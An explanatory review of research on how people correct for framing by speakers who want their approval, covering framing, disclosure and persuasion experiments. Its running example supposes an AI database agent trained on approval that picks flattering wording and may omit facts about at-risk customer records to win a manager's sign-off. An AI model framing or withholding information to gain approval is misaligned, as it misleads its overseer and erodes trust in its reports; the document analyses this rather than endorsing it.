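# Do people correct for framing chosen by a speaker who wants their approval?

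## What it means to correct for a speaker's framing

Framing is the choice of words and emphasis with which a speaker describes a fact or an option. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have found that people judge the same thing differently when it is described differently. In the early experiments, participants mostly read a short text, and researchers paid little attention to who might have written it. In ordinary life, the speaker who chooses the description often gains if the audience says yes. The audience may miss the speaker's interest, notice it but adjust too little, or adjust so much that they discard good information.

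Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's databases asks a manager to approve moving 10,000 customer records to a new system. The proposal reads "97% of records transfer cleanly." It could have read, just as truthfully, "3% of records, 300 of 10,000, will need repair." Suppose also that the agent's developer trained it partly on whether people approved its proposals, so that approval counts in its favor whatever happens to the records afterwards. The agent is then an interested proposer, a speaker who gains if the recipient agrees, whatever the merits. The manager is the approver, the person who decides whether the proposed action goes ahead.

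Some evidence suggests that people with something to gain pick the wording that suits them. In *Playing with words* (2021), participants played a dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) decides how to divide money and the other (the receiver) has to accept the result. Receivers could choose whether the options were worded with "steal" or "boost". Those who chose "steal" were more likely to expect a higher payoff. This is consistent with strategic choice but doesn't prove it, since some may have just liked the word better.

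### Frames and framing effects

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, describe framing as deciding what to say, how to say it and what to leave out. A frame is the resulting wording or emphasis in which a fact or option reaches the recipient. On this definition every proposal has a frame, so the manager couldn't sensibly demand an unframed one, but she could demand both figures.

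*Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing describes the same fact in logically equivalent ways. The agent's two sentences are an example, at least for a manager who already knows that there are 10,000 records and that any record that doesn't transfer cleanly will need repair. Emphasis framing stresses some true facts over others, and the two versions need not contain the same information. The agent would be using it if it mentioned lower storage costs but left out that the 300 faulty records belong to the company's oldest customers.

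The difference matters a good deal for correction. A manager who reads "97%" can subtract to get "3%", but she can't find out about the oldest customers that way. She has to suspect that something is missing, then guess what it is or ask.

A framing effect is the difference in judgment or choice between people given different frames of the same facts. Flusberg and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any change in language that measurably alters a response. In the classic example, from *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) had consumers rate several qualities of ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Consumers gave the "lean" beef better ratings, a difference that Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) summarize in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* as better tasting and less greasy. Levin and Gaeth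 also cite an earlier experiment that found the same pattern when people judged how likely they were to buy the beef, which is closer to a decision.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that framing effects often aren't mistakes, partly because a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can reveal something about what the speaker knows or thinks (they call this information leakage). So a recipient who ignores wording completely is not necessarily ideal.

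### Noticing, distrusting and deciding

When people say that they "saw through" a sales pitch they may mean any of several things, and studies measure them separately.

Detection is noticing that a speaker has an interest, or that the wording serves it. A listener can detect this without discounting what the speaker says. The manager might know how the developer trained the agent, and might even think "of course it led with the 97", but still feel as reassured as she did before because she reasons that the figure came from a test run and is true whoever reports it.

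McKenzie and colleagues report an experiment suggesting that pointing out a speaker's wording does little to correct for its effect. Participants rated ground beef twice, once as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", and 45% of them gave different ratings. The researchers then showed everyone the two descriptions side by side, told them that only the wording differed, and let them revise their ratings. Only 15% of the participants changed anything. Those who had shown the effect rated it as very slightly reasonable to respond differently to the two descriptions (6.4 on an 11-point scale with its midpoint at 6). Nobody in this experiment was selling beef, so it does not test whether people detect a speaker's interest.

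Discounting means giving a message less weight because of the speaker's interest. The manager thinks "it would say that" and raises her private estimate of the repair work from 10 hours to 25. Her team has 40 hours free this month, so she approves anyway. A researcher who recorded only her approval would conclude that the agent's interest made no difference to her, while one who recorded only her trust in the agent would conclude that she corrected for it.

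A small change in belief can also change a decision. If the manager's limit is 40 hours and the flattering sentence moves her estimate from 41 to 39, she approves a proposal she would have refused. A recipient can therefore correct for most of a frame's effect and still make the decision the proposer hoped for.

A listener can also discount the wrong part of the message. Suppose the manager distrusts the agent and concludes that the true rate is probably nearer 90%, when it is 97%, as the agent said. She has discounted the one accurate part of the proposal and still hasn't asked which 300 records will fail. Her distrust might feel like vigilance, but it doesn't correct for emphasis framing.

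The influence of a frame can also fade without any thought about the speaker. In Levin and Gaeth's study, the gap between "lean" and "fat" narrowed once people had tasted the meat. They explain this with an averaging model, in which people combine the impression from the label with the impression from the product, so an informative taste dilutes the effect of the label. The manager could do something similar by migrating a few hundred records as a trial and looking at what breaks. Background knowledge seems to work in a similar way. Leong and colleagues found that people who knew more about basketball were less swayed by whether a player's record listed shots "made" or shots "missed". Neither result involves correcting for a speaker's motives, so researchers have to rule out effects like these before concluding that people made such a correction.

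### Two yardsticks

Researchers have two ways of scoring a correction, and they can disagree badly about the same people.

The shrinkage yardstick is whether the framing effect gets smaller when recipients know that the speaker has a stake in their decision. In the migration case, a researcher would give some managers the "97%" sentence and others the "300 records" sentence, tell half of each group that the agent gains from approval, and compare the framing effect with and without that knowledge. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) used a design of this type in *From preference shifts to information leaks*. Their six experiments, with 1,211 participants, varied whether speaker and listener were collaborating or competing, among other things. The framing effect was consistently smaller under competition.

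This yardstick is appealing because the researcher does not need to know the right answer. McKenzie and colleagues say of consistency tests in general that an experimenter can rarely know which option is best for a given person, but can easily check whether that person's choices agree with each other. However, a consistency test cannot show whether the answers are any good.

The accuracy yardstick compares the recipient's final estimate with the best estimate they could make given what they know about the speaker's bias. It uses that estimate rather than the actual outcome because a single migration can go badly through bad luck. Suppose, for example, that in past migrations with a 3% failure rate, repairs took 40 hours on average, however the agent had worded its proposal. Then 40 hours is the best estimate for every manager.

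| What the managers know and do | Estimate after "97% transfer cleanly" | Estimate after "300 will need repair" | Framing effect | Distance from the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not know of the agent's interest | 25 hours | 55 hours | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Know of it and adjust somewhat | 32 hours | 48 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Know of it and assume the worst | 70 hours | 70 hours | 0 hours | 30 hours |

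The managers who assume the worst are perfect by the shrinkage yardstick, since the wording no longer affects their estimates. But those estimates are off by twice as much as those of the managers who knew nothing, so they do worse by the accuracy yardstick. They are over-discounting, which means giving a message less weight than its evidence deserves because of who sent it. A manager who expects 70 hours of repairs and has 40 available will turn down a migration that she should have approved. A researcher who measures only the gap between frames would mistake this wholesale rejection of the message for successful correction.

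A framing effect of zero is not always the right target. If the agent's record showed that it wrote "300 will need repair" mainly before difficult migrations, that sentence would be a real warning, and managers who read it should give a higher estimate than managers who read the other one.

The accuracy yardstick works only when there is a correct answer to check against. An estimate of repair hours can be checked this way, but the decision to approve the migration may have no correct answer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that people's values are often imprecise: someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which they become indifferent. The manager probably has no exact exchange rate between a faster database and a damaged customer record either, so she could approve under one wording and refuse under the other without either decision being wrong by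 her own standards. The cleanest tests of over-discounting therefore use estimates that the researcher can later check, or decisions whose results eventually become known.

### What each kind of study can show

The accuracy yardstick takes its standard from theory. A model specifies what the speaker knows and gains, which determines what a recipient who understood all of this would believe. It can also show how much the speaker gains from a small shift in belief. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a standard example from economics in which a prosecutor chooses what evidence to put before a judge. If framing slightly changes the judge's starting belief, to odds of two-thirds against one-third, the prosecutor's payoff jumps to 0.66 with no change in the rule for presenting evidence. The payoff jumps because the judge's decision has a threshold, like the manager's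 40 hours, where a slight change in belief produces a different action. A model cannot show whether any real wording moves any real judge by the required amount.

Controlled experiments can settle questions of that kind, at least for the people and wordings they use. The experimenter assigns the frame and the speaker's interest at random, so a difference between groups has a known cause. But random assignment also removes the usual link between wording and facts. In conversation, a speaker usually has a reason for saying "300 will need repair", but in the experiment that wording is chosen at random. A habit that is sensible in everyday life can therefore make a participant look foolish in the laboratory. The stakes in these experiments are also usually small.

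Market data have the opposite strengths. Investors put their own money behind their reading of a message, many invest for a living, and researchers can check investors' judgment against the later outcome. But market data lack random assignment. If investors pay little attention to a self-interested source, they may be discounting it or may have learned the same facts elsewhere, and researchers often can't tell which from prices alone.

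Experiments with AI systems let researchers control the speaker in ways that are hard to achieve with human actors. A researcher can instruct a model to favor one product in half of the conversations, omit the instruction from the other half, and record every word. However, the findings apply to particular models, which developers replace within months. An aim given in instructions also differs from one that a model developed through training on people's approval, as in the migration case. Recipients might respond to both in the same way if the text looks the same to them, but experiments with instructed models do not test that assumption.

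## What a recipient should infer from an interested speaker's words

To judge whether people correct for a speaker's interest by the right amount, a researcher needs to know what the right amount is. It depends on how likely the speaker was to choose those words if the plan is good, and how likely if the plan is bad. The choice of words is evidence about the plan only if those two likelihoods differ.

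A speaker's interest in approval can change how likely they are to use particular words, both when the plan is good and when it is bad. If an interested proposer picks the more flattering of two equivalent wordings, the recipient learns almost nothing about the plan from that choice. But if the same proposer searches all the true facts and reports one that is only weakly favorable, the recipient may have reason to think worse of the plan than before.

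### What a choice between equivalent wordings gives away

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no further information that matters to her decision. "97% of records transfer cleanly" and "3% will need repair" can be logically equivalent without being information equivalent, because the agent writing "97%" and the agent writing "3%" are different events that may have different causes.

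Their formal argument is short. Let C be some background fact that matters to the decision, for example that this migration is going better than migrations usually do. Let "A" and "B" be the two wordings. Suppose speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

It then follows from Bayes' rule that a listener should think C more probable after hearing "A" than after hearing "B":

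P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

The argument depends on whether speakers choose their wording this way, and several experiments suggest that they do. In an experiment by McKenzie and Nelson (2003), people who had to describe a half-filled cup chose "half empty" more often if the cup had started out full. Listeners who were told that a glass was "half empty" tended to think it had been full before. They drew a stronger conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full", which is sensible because people usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is a more unusual choice.

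Listeners might say such things only because the experimenter's question suggests them. Sher and McKenzie (2006) avoided this problem by observing what people did. As McKenzie and colleagues describe it, each participant sat in front of a full cup of water and an empty one, poured water from one into the other so that both held the same amount, and then had to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had been full, and they did not know what the experiment was about.

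Wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In a 1989 experiment, people acting as research supervisors gave a bigger budget to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie (2006) had other participants read that a team was either remarkably good or remarkably bad, then describe its record to a manager. Those describing the good team were more likely to give the number of successes rather than failures. So the supervisors who gave more money to the team with "30 successful" projects were responding to a pattern in how people talk, even though the wording carried no such signal in their experiment.

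None of this shows that these inferences cause framing effects. Leong and colleagues tested that by passing one participant's inference on to another. Participants who read that a high-school basketball player "made 40% of his shots" thought, on average, that a typical player makes 42%, while those who read that he "missed 60% of his shots" thought a typical player makes 49%. The researchers then gave each estimate to a new participant, who saw the player's record in both wordings and rated his value from 0 to 10. Although the new participants all read the same description of the player, they rated him at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

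That is a gap of 1.04 points, compared with 1.51 among participants who simply read one wording and rated the player. The difference between the two gaps could easily be chance, so the experiment shows that inference alone can produce a framing effect but leaves open whether inference accounts for the whole effect.

The finding that basketball knowledge weakens the framing effect comes from a second experiment, in which 364 participants rated a player whom a professional team might recruit. People who know how players usually shoot have less need to infer it from the wording. Leong and colleagues estimated that the effect of describing his free throws as made or missed fell from 2.27 points among people who got every question on a basketball quiz wrong to 0.56 among those who got them all right. The effect of describing a medical treatment by survival or by death was about the same in both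 groups (2.46 and 2.38 points). However, the basketball pattern held only for women, because the men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

### The same words from someone who wants a yes

Suppose the manager thinks, before reading the proposal, that the migration is equally likely to be better or worse than usual. A neutral colleague who knows which it is would choose the "97%" wording with probability 0.8 if it is better and 0.3 if it is worse. Out of 100 such migrations, the colleague would write "97%" for about 40 of the 50 that are better and about 15 of the 50 that are worse. So 40 of the 55 proposals with that wording concern a better migration, and the manager who reads one should raise her probability from 50% to about 73%.

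An interested proposer nearly always uses the flattering wording, whether the migration is better or worse. If the probability is 0.98 in both cases, the proposer would write "97%" about 49 of 50 better migrations and 49 of 50 worse ones, so the manager should still put the chance that the migration is better at 50%.

The table also includes two less clear-cut cases. In one, the interested proposer's wording still depends very slightly on the facts. In the other, the manager thinks the speaker is equally likely to be neutral or interested.

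| Who wrote the proposal | Chance of "97%" if better than usual | Chance of "97%" if worse than usual | Belief that it is better, after "97%" | Belief that it is better, after "3%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral colleague | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% | 22% |
| Interested proposer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 50% | 50% |
| Interested proposer whose wording depends slightly on the facts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 51% | 25% |
| Unknown: neutral or interested, equally likely | 0.89 | 0.64 | 58% | 23% |

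The third row shows that flattering words from an interested proposer are nearly worthless as evidence, but unflattering words can be a serious warning, because something probably made the proposer depart from its usual flattering language.

The manager should therefore ignore the flattering wording. It is evidence against the plan only if the agent is more likely to flatter bad plans than good ones. If the agent wrote "97%" for 98% of the worse migrations and 80% of the better ones, her probability that this is one of the better ones should fall from 50% to about 45%. If it flatters every plan, she has no reason to go below 50%. She should still use the figure itself, which is evidence whoever reports it, and compare it with the failure rates of earlier migrations if she has them.

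Many people seem to accept the first half of this reasoning, that a speaker's wording can be informative. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a patient whose doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her, and reading arguments for or against this made no significant difference. That answer is reasonable if the doctor is neutral, but it would be wrong if the doctor earned a fee from the treatment and always quoted the cure rate. Experiments that make the speaker an opponent test whether people draw this distinction.

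Even a recipient who makes the switch perfectly may show a framing effect, because some of the effect may not come from inference. Leong and colleagues discuss two rival explanations. One is that a positive word brings positive associations to mind, which affect the evaluation. The other, query theory, is that the wording affects which evidence people retrieve first, and that the first search turns up more than later ones. Neither requires the recipient to believe anything about the speaker. Flusberg and colleagues also review cognitive and emotional mechanisms, along with inferences about what the speaker means.

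Suppose the manager's estimate of the repair work differs by 30 hours between the two wordings, with 20 hours due to what she infers about the agent's view of the plan and 10 due to the pleasant picture that "transfer cleanly" evokes. If she then learns how the developer trained the agent and reasons flawlessly about it, a 10-hour gap will remain. A researcher who sees this gap should not conclude that she failed to notice the agent's interest or reasoned badly about it.

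### Why silence should be bad news

A proposer who uses emphasis framing leaves things out, and the recipient has to decide what to infer from the omission. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and private disclosure about product quality, and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Their result is called "unraveling", and a small example shows why.

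Suppose the agent has graded the risk to the company's oldest customers from 1 (severe) to 5 (negligible), and all five grades are equally likely. It can put the true grade in its proposal or leave it out. It wants the manager to believe the grade is high.

1. If the manager thought nothing of an omission, she would assume the average grade, which is 3. An agent with a 4 or a 5 can do better than that by reporting the grade, so it does.
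2. Silence now comes only from agents with a 1, 2 or 3. Their average is 2, so an agent with a 3 does better by reporting.
3. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. An agent with a 2 reports as well.
4. Only an agent with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. A manager who has followed the argument this far reads silence as a 1.

The agent can't hide anything in the end, because hiding a grade is as bad for the agent as reporting the worst one. The manager gets all the information without having to demand it.

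This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must know the grade, and the manager must know that it does. Reporting the grade must take no money or effort. The agent must be able to stay silent but not to report a false grade, perhaps because the manager could check. The manager must know whether the agent benefits from a higher or lower estimate of the grade. Both must follow the reasoning to its end and expect the other to do so too.

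If one of these assumptions fails, reading silence as the worst news can be a mistake. Suppose the agent grades the risk in only half of its migrations, and the manager can't tell which half. Silence may then mean only that the agent never graded the risk. The agent still reports a 3 or better but omits a 1 or a 2, which the manager can't distinguish from no grade. The manager should then read silence as about 2.6, only a little below the average of 3. Treating it as a 1 is over-discounting. The innocent explanation is harder to believe when a film studio won't let critics see a film before it opens, since the studio has presumably seen it.

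In the example, the manager knows exactly which fact is missing, but a real proposal leaves out thousands, and she can't assume the worst about all of them. She can still ask why the agent didn't find better facts than the ones it chose to include.

### A speaker who picks among true facts

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) address that question with a model in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. Under this effect, weak evidence for a conclusion sometimes makes people believe it less. In their example, a prosecutor calls a single witness who has only circumstantial evidence, and the juror then thinks the defendant is more likely to be innocent than before.

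The listener in the model uses Bayes' rule:

L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w, g) × P(w)

Here w is a possible state of the world, such as "the defendant is guilty", and u is what the speaker says or shows. The goal g is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe in, true or not. P(w) is the listener's belief in w beforehand, and L(w | u) is her belief afterwards. S(u | w, g) is the probability that a speaker with goal g would choose u if w were true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener calculates the right-hand side for every possible state and then scales the results to add up to 1.

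The speaker has two aims, to inform and to persuade:

S(u | w, g) ∝ exp{α × [ln L₀(w | u) + β × ln L₀(g | u)]}

L₀ is an imaginary literal listener, who takes everything at face value. L₀(w | u) is the probability she would give to the true state w after hearing the statement u, so the first term favors informative statements. L₀(g | u) is the probability she would give to g, the state the speaker is promoting, so the second term favors persuasive ones. β is how much the speaker cares about persuading, and at β = 0 he only wants to inform. α is how reliably he picks the statement that best serves his aims. At α = 0 he picks at random, and when α is very large he picks the best one almost every time. exp and ln are the exponential and the natural logarithm.

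The literal listener needs a rule as well:

L₀(w | u) ∝ δ(u, w) × P(w)

The term δ(u, w) is 1 if u is true in state w and 0 (or a tiny number) if it isn't. So the listener rules out the states that contradict what she heard and otherwise keeps her old beliefs. This also keeps the speaker mostly honest, because a false statement would lead the listener to rule out the true state, which carries a heavy penalty in the informing term.

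The earlier result about equivalent wordings is a case of the first equation. If the agent writes "97%" with probability 0.98 in both states, S is the same for both and the belief doesn't change. For a weak fact, S differs between the states, because a persuasive speaker shows strong evidence when he has it and is likely to show weak evidence only in the states where he has nothing stronger. The manager should therefore ignore a flattering wording, but may need to treat a weak argument as evidence against the claim it supports.

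A simplified version of the task that Barnett and colleagues gave participants shows the size of the reversal. Somebody hides five sticks, each a whole number of inches long, with every length from 1 to 9 equally likely. You see one stick and want to know the average length of all five. If a stick picked at random is 6 inches long, the other four should average 5, so the expected average of all five is 5.2. But if someone who wants you to think the sticks are long shows you the longest one, and it is only 6 inches, none of the others can be longer, and the expected average is about 3.8.

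| Stick shown | Expected average if it is a random stick | Expected average if it is the longest stick |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 inches | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 8 inches | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 9 inches | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Before seeing any sticks, you would have expected an average length of 5 inches. A 7-inch stick from a motivated speaker is still evidence against his case, an 8-inch stick is roughly neutral, and only a 9-inch stick supports it.

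This calculation assumes that the speaker knows all five sticks. Barnett and colleagues mention related work on faint praise, in which "James has very good handwriting" counts against James only if the writer should have known something better to say. Similarly, if an agent never had access to the customer files, the manager can infer little about the oldest customers from its failure to mention them.

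### What people do with weak evidence

In Barnett and colleagues' Stick Contest experiment, a judge had to decide whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than 5 inches on average. The judge knew that two contestants could see the sticks, that each could show the judge one of them, and that one contestant would win a reward if the judge decided "longer" and the other if the judge decided "shorter".

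The researchers analyzed answers from 723 participants. Participants first saw the set 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 and said which stick each contestant would show. Then, as the judge, they saw a stick from one contestant and reported their belief on a slider with a neutral point of 50. The weakest evidence was a stick one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer".

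Sixty-seven percent of participants had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw the weakest evidence, it backfired, and their average belief in the contestant's case fell to 34.7. The rest had expected a weaker stick, and the weak evidence didn't move them at all, leaving their average at 50.1.

The first group moved in the right direction, perhaps not far enough, but they did not obviously overcorrect. Under the simplified rules above, a judge who saw a random 6-inch stick should put the chance that the average exceeds 5 inches at about 54%, while a judge who was certain that 6 was the longest should put it at about 3%. The group's average of 34.7 is far above 3%, but it may still be reasonable, since a participant who names the longest stick as the contestant's likeliest choice need not be certain of it. In the model that fit the answers best, β was 2.26,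 which describes a speaker with a clear but imperfect preference for strong evidence. If one stick makes "longer" twice as probable to a literal listener as another stick does, this speaker is about five times as likely to show it.

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with others that leave out the speaker. In the best of these, people count evidence in favor only if it reaches some minimum strength, and count weaker evidence against. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the motivated-speaker model scored −16.4 and the minimum-strength model −13.3, a small difference given standard errors above 9 on both scores. The difference between the two groups of participants is better evidence for their model, because a theory without a speaker doesn't explain why people's expectations about contestants should predict their judgments.

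The researchers didn't assign those expectations at random, though. People who expected weaker sticks may also have been less attentive or less motivated, despite the attention checks. Some may have been more sophisticated, expecting contestants to hold back their best stick to seem neutral. Everyone also had to think about the contestants' choices just before judging. The experiment therefore shows that many people can read weak evidence skeptically, but not that they do it without a prompt.

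### What people do with silence

A recipient has even less to go on when the speaker stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument in a simple laboratory game. A sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it, and the receiver then had to act. If unraveling had worked, senders would have ended up disclosing nearly everything.

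Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their own stated beliefs, so their mistakes came from those beliefs and not just from carelessness in acting on them. Many were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

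The five risk grades show how this can last. Suppose managers read a missing grade as a 2.5. Agents with a 1 or a 2 then gain by staying silent, and unraveling stops there. The true average among silent agents is 1.5, so managers overestimate them by a full grade on average. But a manager who had learned the theory and read silence as a 1 would be somewhat too harsh. How low a grade silence implies depends on what other recipients believe, because their beliefs determine which agents stay silent.

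Feedback matters because it can show the receiver what she wasn't shown before. Experimenters can provide it after every round, but the manager would have to find out later whose records had failed and remember that the proposal hadn't mentioned those customers. A column on voluntary disclosure at VoxEU, a site for economic policy research, concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence, which seems right if people rarely get the chance to learn this for themselves.

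Most people in the Stick Contest were suspicious, while many receivers in the disclosure game were too trusting, partly because the two experiments scored skepticism differently. In the Stick Contest, participants counted as skeptical if their belief fell below the neutral point at all. Jin and colleagues asked whether receivers were skeptical enough. Suppose the average grade for a plan is 3, and someone reads a missing grade as 2.5 when she should read it as 1.5. She would count as skeptical under the Stick Contest's scoring, but as too trusting under Jin and colleagues'.

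The rest of the difference may come from how easy the omission is to see. Seeing a 6-inch stick on a scale that runs to 9 prompts the receiver to ask why the contestant didn't show a longer one. With silence, she has to come up with the question herself. Neither experiment varied how easy the omission was to see, so this explanation is a guess.

### When everyone exaggerates

In both of those experiments the speaker could conceal but not lie. A speaker can break a promise, however, and in *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues studied what happens to promises when speakers compete. A receiver could take $2 and leave, or let a sender divide $10 between the two of them. Before the receiver chose, the sender promised an amount, which she was free not to pay. In one version the receiver heard from a single sender. In the other, two senders made promises, and the receiver could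 pick one of them or neither.

Competition led senders to promise more. In the laboratory, the average promise over all rounds rose from $4.90 to $5.90. In an online version with smaller stakes, it rose from 4.75 to 5.15 on the same ten-point scale. The amounts senders paid did not rise significantly, and neither did the amounts receivers expected. Receivers' willingness to play did not change significantly either. They seem to have discounted the promises by about as much as senders had inflated them, without becoming more distrustful overall.

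Casella and colleagues sum this up as "6 is the new 5". More than half the time, lone senders who promised $6 then paid nothing. Under competition, fewer than one in five who promised $6 paid nothing, and the average payment was about the same as after a promise of $5. So the same promise meant something different in the two settings. The evidence about lone senders is thin, though, because they rarely promised $6 (32 times in all the laboratory rounds and 8 times online).

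They explain the change with a model in which some senders hate lying and always pay what they promised, while the rest pay nothing. A lone sender has no reason to promise more than the customary $5, so a higher promise suggests a liar. When there is a rival, an honest sender may promise $6 to avoid losing out, and liars also promise $6 because it wins more often. If five out of six people who promise $6 pay it, the promise is worth $5 on average, the same as an honest promise of $5, so the receiver can treat the two alike.

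The laboratory participants managed this without feedback between rounds, unlike the receivers in the disclosure game. Switching between the roles of sender and receiver may have helped them, but their beliefs after a competitive promise of $6 already peaked at $5 in the first round, before anyone had switched. The even split is also an obvious reference point for a promise of $6 out of $10, so receivers can easily see when a rival has pushed a sender above it.

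Online, where each person played a single round in a few minutes, receivers took the promises more literally. When a competing sender promised 6, the most common expectation was 6, held by 44% of receivers, whereas 73% of those who heard a lone sender promise 5 expected 5. So even these hurried participants discounted the inflated promise somewhat, but fewer of them correctly took it to mean 5.

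## Experiments that vary both the wording and the speaker's interest

Listeners have less reason to suspect a choice between equivalent wordings than an inflated promise, because both wordings are true and neither looks exaggerated. But listeners who learn that the speaker gains if they say yes should still stop treating the choice of wording as a clue.

To test whether listeners correct for a speaker's framing, researchers have to vary both the frame and the speaker's reason for choosing it. Some have made the speaker an opponent. Others have varied something related, such as how free the speaker was to choose, how credible the source was, or which side of a conflict the source was on.

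### When the speaker had no real choice

A wording can be uninformative for reasons other than the speaker's self-interest. In *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, Leong (2020) tested whether people allow for this. In the first experiment, 439 students imagined recruiting for a basketball team and read that a player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrasing, and the other half read that a computer had picked it at random.

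The second group had no reason to infer anything about the player from a random choice. But both groups rated the player as more valuable when they read "made", and the framing effect was not significantly smaller when the computer had chosen.

In the next experiment, students imagined shopping with a friend who picked up a package of ground beef and described it as "85% lean" or "15% fat". Some students saw a picture of the label with the other description torn off, so the friend had read out the only one left. The wording influenced these students about as much as it influenced students whose friend read from an undamaged label.

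Leong then had the friend use the description that was missing from the label. Someone who sees "85% lean" and says "15% fat" has chosen to mention fat, which ought to make the wording more informative than usual. But the framing effect was no larger than when the friend read out the label's own description.

None of the three experiments found any sign of an adjustment, though with about 100 people in each condition, they could have missed a small one. Leong suspects that people interpret wording quickly and without much awareness, and can't combine that process with what they have been told about how the words were chosen. Sher and McKenzie had earlier compared this to meeting a woman whose mouth curls upward because of a nervous disorder. You may know about the disorder and still get the impression that she is happy.

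Leong's results also fit the idea that positive words are appealing in themselves, since "made" sounds just as good when a computer picks it. Either way, the manager in the migration example could learn that "97% of records transfer cleanly" comes from a fixed template the agent fills in, and still find it just as reassuring.

Ghasemi and colleagues also varied how free the speaker seemed to be. This only occasionally reduced the framing effect, mainly in within-subject designs, where the same person responds under more than one condition. Meeting both a free speaker and a restricted one probably draws attention to the difference. Leong's students each met only one kind of speaker, as the manager does when she reads a single proposal.

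### When the speaker is an opponent

Changing the relationship between speaker and listener worked much better. Ghasemi and colleagues preregistered all six of their experiments, recording their plans before they collected the data. In their example, a speaker can describe a gamble as having a 90% chance of winning or a 10% chance of losing. A listener might take the first description as a hint to accept the gamble. That hint is useful if it comes from a collaborator, but a competitor may be hoping that the listener loses.

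The framing effect shrank under competition in both within-subject and between-subject designs. The between-subject result is especially useful because those participants adjusted to a competitor without having a collaborator for comparison.

Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that competition prompts people to think about the speaker more readily than limits on the speaker's choice do. That seems plausible, since most people have much more experience judging a rival's intentions than dealing with computers that choose phrases at random.

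However, the framing effect shrank in these experiments but did not disappear. The remaining effect could mean that people discounted the speaker's wording too little, or just that the positive word appealed to them.

A two-player game came closer to removing the effect. *Friend or Foe?*, a research poster by Leong and McKenzie, describes an experiment with 73 pairs of students. In each pair, one student, the messenger, saw how much water was in a target cup and a hidden cup, and could describe the target cup by either how full or how empty it was. The other student, the guesser, saw only that message and had to say whether the target cup was fuller or emptier than the hidden one.

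The pairs played 16 rounds in which both students earned a point if the guess was right. They then played 16 more in which the guesser still earned a point for a right guess, but the messenger earned one only if the guess was wrong. The full results are in Leong's dissertation.

| | Both gain from a right guess | Messenger gains from a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger used "full" when the target cup was the fuller one | 76% | 58% |
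| Messenger used "full" when the target cup was the emptier one | 27% | 60% |
| Guesser answered "fuller" after a "full" message | 76% | 51% |
| Guesser answered "fuller" after an "empty" message | 33% | 50% |
| Guesses that were right | 77.6% | 54.3% |

The wording changed the guessers' answers by 43 percentage points in the cooperative rounds and by one point in the competitive rounds, where the effect was not statistically significant. The game has a correct answer, and by that standard the guessers were right, on average, to ignore the wording in the competitive rounds, because the messengers' choice of words was then only weakly related to which cup was fuller. The guessers also did not overcorrect as a group. If they had assumed that every message was a trick, they would have answered "emptier" more often after "full" than after "empty".

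A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. If the guesses were independent, a 95% confidence interval for that one-point difference would run from about −5 to +7 points. The real uncertainty is greater because each student made 16 guesses, but an effect near the original 43 points still looks very unlikely.

An average of zero can also hide differences between people. Some guessers may have kept following the wording while others did the opposite. The scores are slight evidence of something like this. Random guessing would be right in 8 of the 16 competitive rounds on average, and the guessers averaged 8.68. Perhaps a few of them noticed a habit in their partner's messages.

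A more serious problem is that the competitive rounds always came second, so tired or bored guessers might have paid less attention to the messages regardless of the scoring rules. Ghasemi and colleagues' between-subject results make it less likely that order explains everything, but they come from a different task.

The guessers also learned after every round whether they had been right. Someone who never thought about the messenger's motives could have stopped relying on "full" just by noticing that it was no longer a useful clue. The manager might wait months to learn how a migration went, and she won't see 16 outcomes in quick succession as the guessers did.

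A follow-up experiment raises another doubt about what the cooperative rounds measured. In the main game, guessers completed a sentence about whether the target cup was fuller or emptier than the hidden cup, so a guesser who heard "full" could answer with the matching word, "fuller". Leong had 49 new pairs play the cooperative version and asked instead whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier than the target. The pairs then followed the usual meaning of the words in 40% of rounds and its exact reverse in another 40%.

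So some of the 43-point effect probably came from matching words. But averaged over the two versions of the question, pairs followed the usual meaning about twice as often as the reverse (53% against 26%), which suggests that ordinary inference also contributed.

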